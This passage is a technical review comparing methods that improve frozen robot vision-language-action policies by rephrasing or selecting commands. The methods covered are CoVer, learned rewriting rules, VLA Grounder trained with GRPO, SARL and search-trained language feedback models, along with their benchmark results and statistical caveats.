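Before the robot moves, GPT-4o receives the instruction and a picture of the scene and writes eight rephrasings, which takes about 11 seconds. For the test instruction "Strategically position the energy can on the wide platter", the rephrasings included "Place the blue can on the yellow plate", which replaces vague words with features visible in the picture. Some rephrasings were wrong, such as one that suggested placing a zucchini on a blue plate when the task was to put it on a towel.

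At the start of each action chunk, the policy generates five candidate chunks for each of the eight wordings. CoVer scores all 40 against the user's own instruction, so a bad rephrasing doesn't change the scoring standard. The system averages the five scores for each wording, picks the wording with the highest average, and executes that wording's highest-scoring chunk. It then repeats this with a new image. The wording can therefore change during a rollout, which makes this a form of closed-loop steering, although the list of wordings stays fixed.

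Scoring the candidates takes about 8 milliseconds, but generating them takes much longer. On the same graphics card, π0.5 needed 56 milliseconds to generate one chunk and 865 to generate 32, and the tests used 40. Kwok and colleagues consider a delay of this size acceptable for slow tabletop work.

#### What the tests found

Kwok and colleagues ran all their tests with instructions that another model had deliberately made awkward, a method known as red-teaming, and never with the standard wordings. On SIMPLER, adding CoVer to the plain π0 raised its success rate from 41.5% to 57.0% on four familiar tasks and from 29.7% to 61.0% on three tasks with unfamiliar objects and clutter. With the π0 fine-tuned on rephrased instructions, CoVer raised success from 44.0% to 65.5% on the familiar tasks and from 48.7% to 62.0% on the others. The paper's summary reports these last two gains as "22%" and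 "13%", which are percentage points.

The title's claim that verification can beat more policy training is based on a different comparison, in which the plain π0 with CoVer outperformed the fine-tuned π0 without it by 13 points on the familiar tasks and 12 on the others. Kwok and colleagues estimate that training the verifier took about a quarter of the computation needed for fine-tuning on rephrased instructions.

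CoVer also improved success rates in two other tests, though these are weaker evidence. In PolaRiS, a simulated benchmark with cluttered kitchen and tabletop scenes, it raised the average success rate of π0.5 on three tasks from 3.8% to 13.1%. Most of that gain came from one task, scrubbing a frying pan, which rose from 10.7% to 33.3%. On a real WidowX arm, CoVer's success rates on two tasks were 30 and 60 percentage points higher than those of the fine-tuned π0.

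It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the words. When Kwok and colleagues gave the plain π0 one randomly chosen rephrasing for the whole rollout, its average success rates barely changed, at 42.3% on the familiar tasks and 28.7% on the others. Success on some single tasks changed a lot, rising from 27% to 41% for putting a spoon on a towel and falling from 17% to 1% for stacking blocks. Kwok and colleagues did not test a system that kept the original instruction and used CoVer only to choose between motions, so better motions could account for much of the gain.

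### Rules learned from other tasks

Watts and Cui choose the wording once and do not change the motions. Their method starts from 5,453 scores, each for one phrasing of one task. For eight tasks, the scores are success rates over 36 simulated rollouts per phrase. For another 208 tasks from BridgeData, the simulator had no matching scene, so they scored phrases using the gripper comparison with recorded demonstrations instead.

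They then gave the scores to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and had it write 10 to 20 rules for rephrasing requests. Three copies of the model drafted rules, another criticised them, and another combined the results. One rule was never to replace "plate" with "dish". Another was to use "coke" instead of "cola", "soda" or a bare "can". A third was to change "onto" to "on" and "into" to "in". A person can see from such rules why a request changed, which is harder with a verifier's scores.

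At deployment, one model uses a picture of the scene to describe the request, and a second model rewrites the request according to the rules. The policy receives the rewritten sentence for the whole rollout. The robot waits about 12 seconds if Claude does the rewriting, about 20 with Google's Gemini, and about 4 with Qwen, a small open model that runs locally. The policy then runs at its normal speed.

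#### The results on new tasks

Watts and Cui tested the rules on 12 simulated tasks that they had set aside weeks before collecting any evidence, using the version of π0 already trained on rephrased instructions. Gemini wrote 72 convoluted requests and 186 natural ones for the test. Another 363 came from acquaintances of the researchers, aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask a child, an adult and a robot to do it.

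Without the rules, the policy succeeded on 23% to 26% of rollouts. The best rules raised this by about 4 to 6.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 16% to 27%, depending on the phrases and on the model that applied the rules. The gain was similar across the three rewriting models, and most of it came from tasks with unfamiliar nouns. The rewritten requests still did worse than the standard wordings, which had a success rate of 36.1%.

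For ordinary speech, a good part of the benefit comes from having a language model restate the request plainly, even without learned rules. Watts and Cui tested this by having the same models rewrite the requests with one generic rule. The generic rule did not help on the convoluted requests, where the learned rules beat it by 23% to 29% relative. The learned rules' advantage was smaller on people's own requests, at 6% to 11%, and on Gemini's natural requests, at 5% to 7%, where one of the three results was not statistically significant.

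*Plug and Think Structured Reasoning for Vision Language Action Models* (Wei, 2026) describes a related system that also changes the text once, before the robot moves. The system adds a list of subgoals to the original instruction and passes both to an unmodified OpenVLA. The average gain on LIBERO was 5.45%.

#### The same method on another policy

Watts and Cui repeated the experiment with π0.5 on 20 LIBERO tasks. The rules raised the success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% on the ten tasks from the policy's fine-tuning set and made no difference on the other ten. A few word replacements explain most of the improvement. Replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove" raised success by 45 points on the phrases that used those words, but only about 9 of the 200 test phrases did. Replacing "onto" with "on" and "into" with "in" raised success by only 2.5 points but applied to about 50 phrases.

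The "stove" rule helps on a new task only if that task also involves a stove and the policy has the same trouble with other names for the stove. This is useful in a kitchen where the same objects appear every day, but it transfers less broadly than learning how a policy responds to language in general.

Requiring a rule to hold on every task also limits what it can do. Adding "purple" to the eggplant helped π0 on one task and hurt it on another, so no fixed rule about the word can be right for both. When Watts and Cui first asked for rules that held across all LIBERO tasks, the resulting rules changed little and brought no gain. They got the improvement only after asking for rules that helped on average, and such rules will sometimes make a request worse.

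Trial-and-error methods such as VLA Grounder and semantic reinforcement learning learn from attempts at the task itself. The rules have the advantage of working on a task the robot has never tried, though they still require rollouts on the tasks that supply the evidence.

### Two tests of the same verifier

Watts and Cui also ran CoVer on their 12 tasks, and it did worse than using the original instruction. The table shows their results alongside those of Kwok and colleagues for the π0 trained on rephrased instructions. All figures are success rates, with differences in percentage points.

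| Test | Without CoVer | With CoVer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues, four familiar tasks, awkward wording | 44.0% | 65.5% | +21.5 |
| Kwok and colleagues, three tasks with unfamiliar objects, awkward wording | 48.7% | 62.0% | +13.3 |
| Watts and Cui, 12 tasks, convoluted wording | 24.5% | 21.6% | −2.9 |
| Watts and Cui, 12 tasks, natural wording | 26.0% | 22.8% | −3.2 |
| Watts and Cui, 12 tasks, standard wording | 36.1% | 26.4% | −9.7 |

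The policy is unlikely to explain the difference, because both teams took their fine-tuned π0 from the same earlier work. CoVer's larger gain, 31 points with unfamiliar objects, was on the plain π0, which Watts and Cui did not test, so it isn't comparable with their results.

The measure of success also differs. Kwok and colleagues count a rollout as successful if the robot completes the task at any point, while Watts and Cui check the scene at the 60th step, so a rollout fails if the robot places an object correctly and then knocks it away. When Watts and Cui recalculated their results with the more generous measure, all the success rates rose by similar amounts and CoVer still came last.

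The tasks are a more plausible reason. In the three tasks with unfamiliar objects, Kwok and colleagues used scenes with objects that are easy to confuse, such as a red Coca-Cola can next to the blue Red Bull can that the robot should pick up. A verifier that compares motions with the instruction has an obvious error to catch there. Such confusion seems rarer in the scenes of Watts and Cui, whose check for ambiguous phrases found nothing to remove for π0. But this can't fully explain the difference, because CoVer's gain was even larger on the four familiar tasks.

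The number of wordings tested matters too. Kwok and colleagues used one awkward sentence for each SIMPLER task, seven in total. They repeated the rollouts with different random seeds, but that doesn't show how the result would vary with different sentences. Since changing one word can move success by tens of points, seven sentences are a small sample. Watts and Cui used 72 convoluted and 186 natural requests. Their small losses on those sets are better evidence about typical requests than their larger loss on the standard wordings, which rests on 12 sentences, a set they warn is too small to support firm conclusions.

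Part of that larger loss may come from rewording a sentence the policy already handled well. Rewriting the standard wordings with one generic rule lowered the success rate from 36.1% to 30.5%, with no verifier involved.

The two teams may also have run the verifier differently. Watts and Cui ran CoVer's code with the verifier switched off and reproduced the published results for the unmodified policy, which suggests that their simulator was set up correctly. They do not report running it with the verifier on for the seven sentences that Kwok and colleagues used. That test would show whether the published gain can be reproduced and, if so, whether it depends on those tasks and sentences.

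For now, the results of Kwok and colleagues support using CoVer where people phrase requests awkwardly and the tasks resemble those in their study. Watts and Cui's results show that the gain does not necessarily carry over to other tasks on the same simulated arm, so anyone adding CoVer to a policy should first check that it does not worsen performance on ordinary requests. Neither result shows whether verification works in general.

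Other evidence suggests that a verifier has to suit the policy it judges. RoboMonkey, an earlier verifier trained on the motions of OpenVLA, reduced the plain π0's success rate from 41.5% to 7.5% on the four familiar tasks. Kwok and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between the two policies' motions. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a small verifier trained on a frozen π0.5's own successes and failures to choose between two candidate chunks. Success rose from 78.8% to 82.3% on four LIBERO tasks and from 44.7% to 67.3% on three real-world tasks. Choosing between the chunks at random gave no gain in simulation, so the improvement there came from the verifier's choices.

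Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiVeR*, found that such verifiers are hard to train partly because the candidate motions are nearly identical for most of a rollout, when the choice between them hardly matters. It matters mainly at a few moments, such as just before a grasp, so they gave those moments more weight in training. Their verifier beat the policy's first attempt by up to 13.6 points and the best competing method by up to 3.4.

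Both verifiers choose between motions without changing the command's wording. They also depend on rollouts of the policy on the same tasks, 100 per task for Hsieh and colleagues and 30 per task for Park and colleagues in simulation.

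## How can trial and error teach a model which commands work?

A system can also learn which commands work by running the frozen policy with different ones and checking whether the task succeeds, rather than predicting what will work from demonstrations, verifiers or rules. Shodiev and colleagues do this with VLA Grounder, which writes one command before the robot moves. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents SARL (Semantic Action Reinforcement Learning), which can change the command as the robot works.

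### Writing one command from the first picture

VLA Grounder uses Qwen3.5-9B, an open vision-language model, to write its commands. The model receives the first camera image, the user's request and a fixed set of guidelines that Shodiev and colleagues based on the failures of robot policies. Under these guidelines, each command should be one short sentence in everyday words. The model should keep an object's name unless the robot is unlikely to recognise it, in which case it should describe how the object looks. The guidelines also encourage trying different cues, such as colour, shape and position. The model may write up to ten sentences of reasoning first, but the policy receives only the final command, which stays the same for the whole rollout.

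In one example, the request was "put carrot on sunrise icon", and the table held three white cards with simple drawings. The model wrote "Place the carrot on the white card with the yellow sun symbol". To follow this command, the policy only has to find a white card with something yellow on it and doesn't need to recognize a sunrise icon.

The model can't learn from the guidelines which of several reasonable descriptions a particular policy responds to, so Shodiev and colleagues train it on the results of simulated rollouts. For each picture and request, the model writes a group of commands, and the robot attempts the task once with each. Training then raises the probability of the commands that did better than the rest of their group. This training changes only the model that writes the commands.

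### The group comparison

The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for teaching language models to solve mathematics problems. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and that network is usually about as large as the first. GRPO avoids this by using the group's average reward as the expected reward. For command k, the normalised advantage is

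A_k = (R_k − mean(R)) / (sd(R) + δ)

where R_k is the reward from the rollout with that command, mean(R) and sd(R) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

In an invented example, the model writes eight commands for the sunrise request, and the carrot lands on the right card with two of them. Each successful command gets a reward of 1 and each failed one gets 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful command therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.73, and each failed one has −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. The update makes the successful commands more likely and the failed ones slightly less likely. The table shows how the advantage changes with the number of successes.

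| Successes in a group of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

The update also limits how far one group can move the model. Let ρ be the probability of a piece of text under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. In the version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, training maximises

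min[ ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ]

along with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a successful command gains nothing more from that group once its text has become 20% more probable.

Dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap between a rare success and a common one. Without the division, a single success among eight attempts would have an advantage of 0.875 and each of four successes 0.5, compared with 2.65 and 1.00 in the table. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models with rewards, describes this extra weight on groups with little variation as a bias. But it also notes that removing the division would give less weight to groups with a few successes among many failures, which may be valuable for learning. The frozen π0 completed only 6.2% of the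 tasks that involve arrows, so a rare success there is informative. But a robot policy may also succeed or fail by luck, and VLA Grounder runs one rollout per command, so some of the commands with the largest advantages were probably lucky. Training needs many groups for the luck to average out.

### When different sentences produce the same motion

If all eight commands fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is why language aliasing, where different sentences produce nearly the same motions, is a problem for this kind of training. Shodiev and colleagues define two commands c and c′ as aliases if

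π(· | o, c) ≈ π(· | o, c′) for many camera images o

where π is the frozen policy. For example, "put the carrot on the sunrise icon" and "place the carrot onto the sunrise icon" may lead to the same wrong card. A group made up of such variants uses eight rollouts to measure one behaviour. If the behaviour succeeds half the time, the group does produce nonzero advantages, but they come only from luck and teach the model to prefer one meaningless variant over another.

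The guidelines are meant to reduce this waste by calling for commands that give the robot different information about the scene, such as "the left card" or "the card with the yellow drawing". If one of these works and another doesn't, what the model learns from the difference is more likely to help in other scenes.

Shodiev and colleagues say that aliasing is common when rewrites change only grammar or replace a word with a near-synonym, but they do not measure how often it happens. Watts and Cui's stove commands are a counterexample, since the near-synonyms "fire up" and "turn on" had success rates 94 points apart. Whether two sentences are aliases depends on the policy and the task, so a person can't reliably rule out a rewrite by reading it.

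### Results in simulation

Shodiev and colleagues tested VLA Grounder on two benchmarks, with frozen versions of π0 and OpenVLA. The first, VL-Think, comes from *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025). A simulated WidowX arm has to put a carrot on the board that matches a named concept, such as a weather icon, a traffic sign or an arrow pointing left. The motion is always nearly the same, so the benchmark mostly tests whether the policy can identify the board the instruction refers to.

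VLA Grounder raised π0's average success rate from 18.3% to 40.0% and OpenVLA's from 24.4% to 63.9%. These averages leave out one of the benchmark's eight kinds of task, the one with odd and even numbers. The largest gain was 49 points, for OpenVLA on arrows. π0 did not improve when the request already named a colour, scoring 45.3% before and 44.8% after.

The colour result also roughly indicates how often π0 can place the carrot when the instruction is easy to follow, so π0's steered average of 40.0% may be close to the best it can reach through instructions alone. The success rate does not distinguish choosing the wrong board from dropping the carrot. If every scene has three cards, as in the sunrise example, an arm that always put the carrot on a random card would succeed a third of the time.

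The second benchmark, RL4VLA, comes from *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), which used it to test policies whose own weights had been trained with reinforcement learning and found that PPO worked better than GRPO. VLA Grounder helped less on the two tasks that add distracting objects and plates. On average across these tasks, π0 rose from 20.6% to 26.8% and OpenVLA from 57.0% to 64.0%, but two of the four individual gains are no larger than the variation that Shodiev and colleagues report between repeated measurements. In a third task, Pepper, which always uses the same object, π0 rose from 39.1% to 89.6%, so it could already perform the necessary motion.

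The trained model wrote short commands. On VL-Think it often replaced the name of a symbol with the position of a white card. On RL4VLA it usually kept familiar words such as "plate" and used colour and shape to describe the object to pick up.

The vision-language model recognises the symbol, and the frozen policy only needs to find a card. Shodiev and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read task information from OpenVLA's internal activations. Its accuracy rose from 66.6% with the original instruction to 89.3% with the rewritten command. This shows that the new wording affects the policy's internal activations, but the information may be easier to read out only because the command states the answer more directly.

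### Rewards, guidelines and model size

Shodiev and colleagues ran the same model with only the guidelines, with only reward training, and with both, to find out how much of the gain came from reward training. The table gives the average success rates.

| Policy and benchmark | Original instruction | Guidelines only | Rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, VL-Think | 18.3% | 20.8% | 37.3% | 40.0% |
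| OpenVLA, VL-Think | 24.4% | 34.6% | 47.3% | 63.9% |
| π0, RL4VLA (two tasks) | 20.6% | 22.4% | 24.2% | 26.8% |
| OpenVLA, RL4VLA (two tasks) | 57.0% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

In every row, reward training contributes more than the guidelines. With the guidelines alone, a capable vision-language model added only 2.5 points to π0's score on VL-Think and lowered π0's score on the colour tasks by about 9 points, even though such a model can presumably recognise most of these symbols without training.

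The guidelines helped reward training a lot only for OpenVLA on VL-Think, where they added 16.6 points. For π0 they added 2.7 points on average, and the model did slightly better without them on three of the seven task types. If aliasing were a serious obstacle, removing the guidelines should have hurt π0 too. The guidelines' value seems to depend on the policy, and this experiment doesn't show whether they help by preventing aliasing or by suggesting better sentences from the start.

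Model size also matters. A 4-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family reached a 26.5% success rate with π0 on VL-Think, compared with 40.0% for the larger model. On the colour tasks, it reduced the success rate from 45.3% to 35.0%.

### Comparison with other prompt optimisers

Several methods improve a prompt automatically without training the model that writes it. In *TextGrad*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) use one language model call to criticise the result of a prompt and another to revise the prompt in response. They call the criticism a "textual gradient" because it indicates which way to change the prompt, as a gradient does for a network's weights.

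*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has a language model read records of complete attempts, explain what went wrong and propose a new prompt. GEPA keeps the new prompt if it scores better on a small batch of examples. It then continues from any prompt that is the best so far on at least one example, which keeps the search from settling too early on one approach.

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average over six text tasks while using up to 35 times fewer rollouts. Shodiev and colleagues found the opposite order for their complete system, VLA Grounder. With OpenVLA on VL-Think, VLA Grounder reached 63.9%, compared with 55.2% for GEPA and 38.6% for TextGrad, both using GPT-4o. With π0 on the Pepper task, VLA Grounder reached 89.6%, GEPA 61.7% and TextGrad 44.3%.

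The methods in these tests used different language models. When Shodiev and colleagues reran both optimisers with Qwen3.5-9B, TextGrad fell to 34.7% and GEPA to 49.2%, so VLA Grounder's lead grew. But GRPO without the guidelines reached only 47.3%, slightly less than GEPA with the same model. The results support combining rewards with guidelines, but they are weak evidence that reward training alone beats a good prompt optimiser. Shodiev and colleagues also note that the methods had unequal budgets.

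GEPA and TextGrad may lack useful feedback in robotics. On text tasks, GEPA can read the model's reasoning or a compiler's error message. A robot rollout scored only for success provides a one or a zero, which gives a critic little to explain. Shodiev and colleagues observed that the two optimisers often changed punctuation or style, and such edits are likely to produce aliases.

### Transfer to another policy and a real arm

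Most of what the model learns from reward training seems to be general, such as describing objects by how they look, rather than specific to one policy. Shodiev and colleagues tested this by using models trained with one policy to command another on the two RL4VLA tasks with several objects. The model trained with OpenVLA raised π0's success rate from 20.6% to 29.7%, while the model trained with π0 itself raised it to 26.8%. The model trained with π0 raised OpenVLA's success rate from 57.0% to 62.0%, while OpenVLA's own model raised it to 64.0%. The gains on these tasks are small for every version, though, and the researchers did not run this test on VL-Think, where the gains are larger.

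They also used the model trained in simulation with π0 on a physical robot without further training. The robot was a small SO-101 arm controlled by a frozen policy, MolmoAct2. Each instruction named one of three objects in front of the gripper. Over five instructions with ten trials each, successes rose from 26 to 38 out of 50 (52% to 76%), a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

A trial counted as a success if the gripper reached the area above the right object. The arm did not have to grasp or lift anything, even though the instructions said "pick up". The result shows better object selection on a real robot, but not how many tasks the arm would have completed.

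The commands were sometimes strange. "Pick up the charger" became "pick up the white cylinder", and success rose from 4 to 8 out of 10. "Pick up the toy building block" became "pick up the brown cylinder", and success rose from 3 to 6. The experiment's objects also included toy cylinders, so in a different scene the same command could send the arm to the wrong object.

### Do the rewrites keep the request's meaning?

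The reward doesn't depend on the command's wording, so an unfaithful command can be rewarded too. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) deliberately uses this freedom, varying the prompt to explore while training the policy's own weights. VLA Grounder's guidelines encourage faithful commands but can't enforce them, and they allow the model to call a target by the name of something simpler that it resembles.

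Shodiev and colleagues audited 6,416 commands that the model had written for the two RL4VLA tasks with several objects. They recreated the scene for each command and used the untrained version of Qwen3.5-9B to judge whether the command still named the same object to pick up and the same place to put it. By this test, 98.89% did, and the lowest rate for any group was 97.76%. The 71 commands that failed included wrong descriptions, confusion between watering cans and cups, and targets that were not plates. About 85% of all the commands mentioned a colour, and 63% kept the object's original name.

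Shodiev and colleagues point out that the judge and the model that wrote the commands belong to the same family and may make the same mistakes. A model that confuses a watering can with a cup when writing commands is likely to do so again when judging them, so the true error rate is probably higher than 1.11%. In Li and colleagues' study, a person rejected 78 of 240 paraphrases that an automatic judge had accepted.

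The audit also left out VL-Think, where the commands differ most from the original wording. Changing a request for the "yield sign" to one for the white card on the left is correct only if the model identified the sign correctly. If it didn't, the policy could carry out the command perfectly and still put the carrot in the wrong place.

### Changing the command during the rollout

A single command can't help much when a task has several stages. Bhatia and colleagues asked a frozen version of π0.5 to move a hammer to a plate and then grasp a mushroom. The arm instead moved the mushroom to the plate and picked up a spoon. The policy could do each part of the task when given the right commands, so SARL learns which command to issue at each moment.

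It does this with a value function, a small network that estimates how much future reward to expect after issuing command ℓ in state s. This estimate is written Q(s, ℓ). The system chooses between the available commands at random but favours those with high values:

p(ℓ | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, ℓ) / T )

When the number T is low, the model chooses the highest-scoring command almost every time. Raising T makes it try other commands more often.

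#### Learning from each step

VLA Grounder learns only from the result of a whole rollout. SARL uses temporal-difference learning, which updates the value of a command from the estimated value of the state that follows it. After each step, training moves Q(s, ℓ) towards

r + γ · Σ over ℓ′ of p(ℓ′ | s′) · Q(s′, ℓ′)

where r is the reward from that step, s′ is the next state, ℓ′ runs over the commands available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less.

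Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gripper is above the hammer and the system issues "move down to grasp the hammer". The gripper closes on the hammer, but the task isn't finished, so the reward is 0. In the new state, two commands are available, with estimated values of 0.8 and 0.2. If T is 0.2, the system chooses the better one about 95% of the time, which makes the new state worth about 0.77. With γ at 0.99, training moves the value of "move down to grasp the hammer" towards about 0.76.

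Credit for an eventual success can spread back this way to the commands that made it possible. SARL also stores every step and trains on it repeatedly, while GRPO learns from new rollouts from the current model.

#### Where the candidate commands come from

Comparing every possible sentence would be impractical, so a vision-language model from Google's Gemini family proposes a short list based on the current camera image and the task. The list includes commands at several levels of detail, such as "grasp the mushroom in the pot", "move left" or "move down to the mushroom and grasp it". On the physical arm, Gemini generates about eight candidates and refreshes them every 20 control steps. The value function can switch between them at every step.

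SARL stores the first 32 to 100 commands it encounters, depending on the task. Once the store is full, Gemini can choose only from those commands. The value function treats each one as a separate numbered option, which makes learning fast but gives the network no information that "grasp the mushroom" and "pick up the mushroom" are related. Bhatia and colleagues had hoped to represent commands by their meaning, so that experience with one phrase would carry over to similar ones, but they found this difficult with existing text representations.

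#### Tasks and results

The physical tests used a WidowX arm and a π0.5 policy fine-tuned on BridgeData. Besides the hammer task, the robot had to put a banana in the right-hand pot and a piece of sushi in a bowl, move the left of two stuffed toys to the largest bowl, and move a pot lid to a towel. For each task, Bhatia and colleagues first collected three demonstrations, in which a person gave the policy a series of spoken-style instructions and did not have to control the arm directly.

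SARL reportedly raised success from near zero to as much as 80% after 60 to 100 rollouts. Each measurement on the physical arm used ten rollouts. Eight successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 44% and 97%, so success clearly improved from near zero, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The simulation experiments used ten long LIBERO tasks and a π0.5 model fine-tuned on 90 other tasks from the benchmark. SARL improved performance on five tasks and matched the other methods on one that was already nearly solved. No method solved the remaining four.

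Bhatia and colleagues compared SARL with three alternatives:

- Diffusion Steering via Reinforcement Learning (DSRL) keeps the original instruction and learns which random numbers the policy should start from when it generates a motion.
- Residual reinforcement learning also keeps the original instruction and learns small corrections to add to the policy's motions.
- A Gemini model chooses the commands itself, using the images and commands from earlier in the same rollout, and does not learn from one rollout to the next.

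The two methods that adjust motions only learned well on tasks where the policy was already close to succeeding. This makes sense because small changes to a motion towards the spoon will not lead the arm to the hammer. Choosing commands with Gemini worked better than the original instruction but worse than SARL. When Gemini's command named the hammer, the policy reached for a spoon, and when the command was "drop the sushi in the bowl", the gripper opened before it reached the bowl. Both commands look reasonable, so the system has to try them to find out that they fail.

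In simulation, SARL's list of commands included "reset to home", which runs a separate controller that returns the arm to its starting position. Bhatia and colleagues found this necessary for progress on the long LIBERO tasks. The Gemini baseline could use it too, but the two motion-based methods could not, so some of SARL's lead over them may come from the extra controller and not from better wording. DSRL also received no demonstrations on the physical arm, because it can't use them.

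### Choosing between the two methods

Nobody has tested VLA Grounder and SARL on the same tasks, and their success rates come from different policies and benchmarks. The table compares how they work.

| | VLA Grounder | SARL |
|---|---|---|
| When the command can change | Never during a rollout | Every control step on the physical arm, every 120 steps in simulation |
| What training changes | A 9-billion-parameter model that writes commands | A small network that scores stored commands |
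| Training rollouts | 76,800 with π0, 12,800 with OpenVLA, all simulated | 60 to 100 per task, plus three demonstrations on the physical arm |
| For a new task | Can write a command without more training | Must learn the values again |
| During use | One model call before the robot moves | Repeated calls to Gemini |

SARL suits tasks that have several stages or where the robot may need to recover from a missed grasp, while VLA Grounder suits short tasks where the main difficulty is that the policy doesn't recognise what the person asked for.

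VLA Grounder uses far more training rollouts than SARL. At a minute per rollout, 12,800 rollouts on a physical arm would take about nine days without a break, and 76,800 would take 53 days. VLA Grounder therefore needs a simulator, where its training took about 80 hours on two graphics cards. SARL's 100 rollouts would take under two hours, plus the time spent waiting for Gemini. Bhatia and colleagues list this wait as one of the method's two main limitations.

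The advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows, because SARL needs new rollouts for each one. At 100 rollouts per task, it would reach VLA Grounder's 12,800 after 128 tasks. This calculation assumes that VLA Grounder's training carries over to all of them, but the evidence for that comes from only a handful of similar object-selection tasks. Jeong and colleagues aim for both benefits by searching for good command sequences and then training one model to issue them across tasks.

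SARL also requires more of the frozen policy than VLA Grounder does. SARL's shorter commands, such as "move left" or "move down and close", work only if the policy learned to follow such instructions. Bhatia and colleagues name this as the other main limitation, since the policy must behave differently in response to different commands. PALO had the same requirement for its frozen policy. VLA Grounder only needs the policy to respond to a better description of the object, which a policy trained only on whole-task labels may still do.

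## How is a search over commands turned into a model that keeps instructing the robot?

Jeong and colleagues train a language feedback policy in two phases. In the first, a small vision-language model learns to output the next step of a task from the current camera images. In the second, a search tests different wordings of those steps on the frozen robot policy, and the small model trains on the wording that works best. The trained model then instructs the robot without further searching.

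### Learning to narrate

The first phase uses up to 50 videos of a robot carrying out each task. For each video, Molmo2-8B, a model that can analyse video, writes a numbered plan in short imperative sentences. For the cube task, the plan might begin with "pick up the green cube" and "place the green cube in the blue basket". The plans vary between videos of the same task, so the team keeps the most frequent one. Molmo2-8B then processes each video again, with frame numbers visible, and marks where each step of that plan starts and ends. Every frame now has a command, and the same step has the same wording in every video.

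The small model is Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. It receives the wrist camera view, the fixed camera view and the original instruction, and learns to output the command for that moment. The training objective is the same as for a robot policy that learns from demonstrations, except that the targets are narrated commands instead of motions.

The narrating model can already instruct the robot, but its words come from a video model's description of the task, and the frozen policy may not respond to them.

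### Searching over whole sequences

In the second phase, GPT-5.4 receives the original instruction and the plan, and writes 16 new versions of the whole plan, each with the same number and order of steps. Some versions change only the verbs, some only the names of the objects, and some both. A version can also replace an object's name with "it". The system then runs the frozen policy with each version.

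In simulation, each of the 16 sequences gets 25 rollouts, and the best eight get 75 more, for a total of 1,000 rollouts per task and 10,000 for the ten training tasks. On the physical arm, each sequence gets 10 rollouts and the best eight get 20 more, for a total of 320 per task and 1,280 for four tasks. At a minute per rollout, the four tasks would occupy the arm for about 21 hours. These totals exclude the rollouts with the original instruction, which the team needs to calculate the language improvement.

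This is fewer than the roughly 1,700 rollouts per task that Watts and Cui used to find one good sentence, but at least ten times SARL's 60 to 100.

### How much of the winner's score is luck?

Suppose all 16 sequences succeed exactly half the time. The score from 25 rollouts has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so some sequences will score above 50% by chance. On average, the highest of 16 equally good candidates scores about 1.77 standard errors above its true rate (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). The top-scoring sequence would therefore appear to succeed about 68% of the time, although it is no better than the others.

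This error is common in systems that keep whichever candidate scores highest. Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better. When they used the same 16 questions to choose every winner, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on other questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. With 16 questions, the validation scores of GEPA, the prompt optimiser that Shodiev and colleagues compared with VLA Grounder, overstated its gains by as much as 26 points.

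The second round of the robot search reduces the error in two ways. The 75 new rollouts are independent of the luck that got a sequence into the best eight, and their larger number lowers the standard error to 5.8 points. Still assuming that every sequence succeeds half the time, the best of the eight will appear to succeed about 58% of the time. Combining the rollouts from both rounds gives nearly the same figure. The same calculation for the physical arm, which had fewer rollouts, gives 78% after the first round and 66% after the second.

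The second round also makes the search more likely to find a sequence that is truly better. Suppose one sequence succeeds 65% of the time and the other 15 each succeed 50% of the time. After the first round, the better sequence would have the highest score only about 40% of the time, but it would be among the top eight more than 90% of the time. After the second round, the search would choose it about 80% of the time.

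Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish the error in the winner's score from regret, which is the loss from choosing something other than the best option:

regret = max over k of μ_k − μ_winner

where μ_k is the true average result of option k. Choosing the option with the highest score works well for keeping regret low, even though that score is a poor forecast of future results. Jeong and colleagues use the search mainly to choose a sequence, so regret matters more to them. An unbiased forecast requires testing the winner on new rollouts that played no part in choosing it. Their published success rates do come from new rollouts with the trained model, so lucky scores during the search don't inflate them.

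### Training on the winning commands

For each task, the team collects 50 successful rollouts that used the winning command sequence. It then trains the narrating model on the images and commands from those rollouts.

The approach follows expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber developed for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). The expert is a slow search that plays out many possible continuations from a position, and the apprentice is a neural network that learns to choose the same moves quickly. The apprentice then guides the next search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats. In one test, a search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the same search without it.

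In the robot system, the language feedback policy (the apprentice) learns from the search over command sequences (the expert). The search needs 1,000 rollouts to find good commands for one task, while the trained model produces a command from the current images in a fraction of a second. The model can also produce commands for scenes and tasks that the search never covered.

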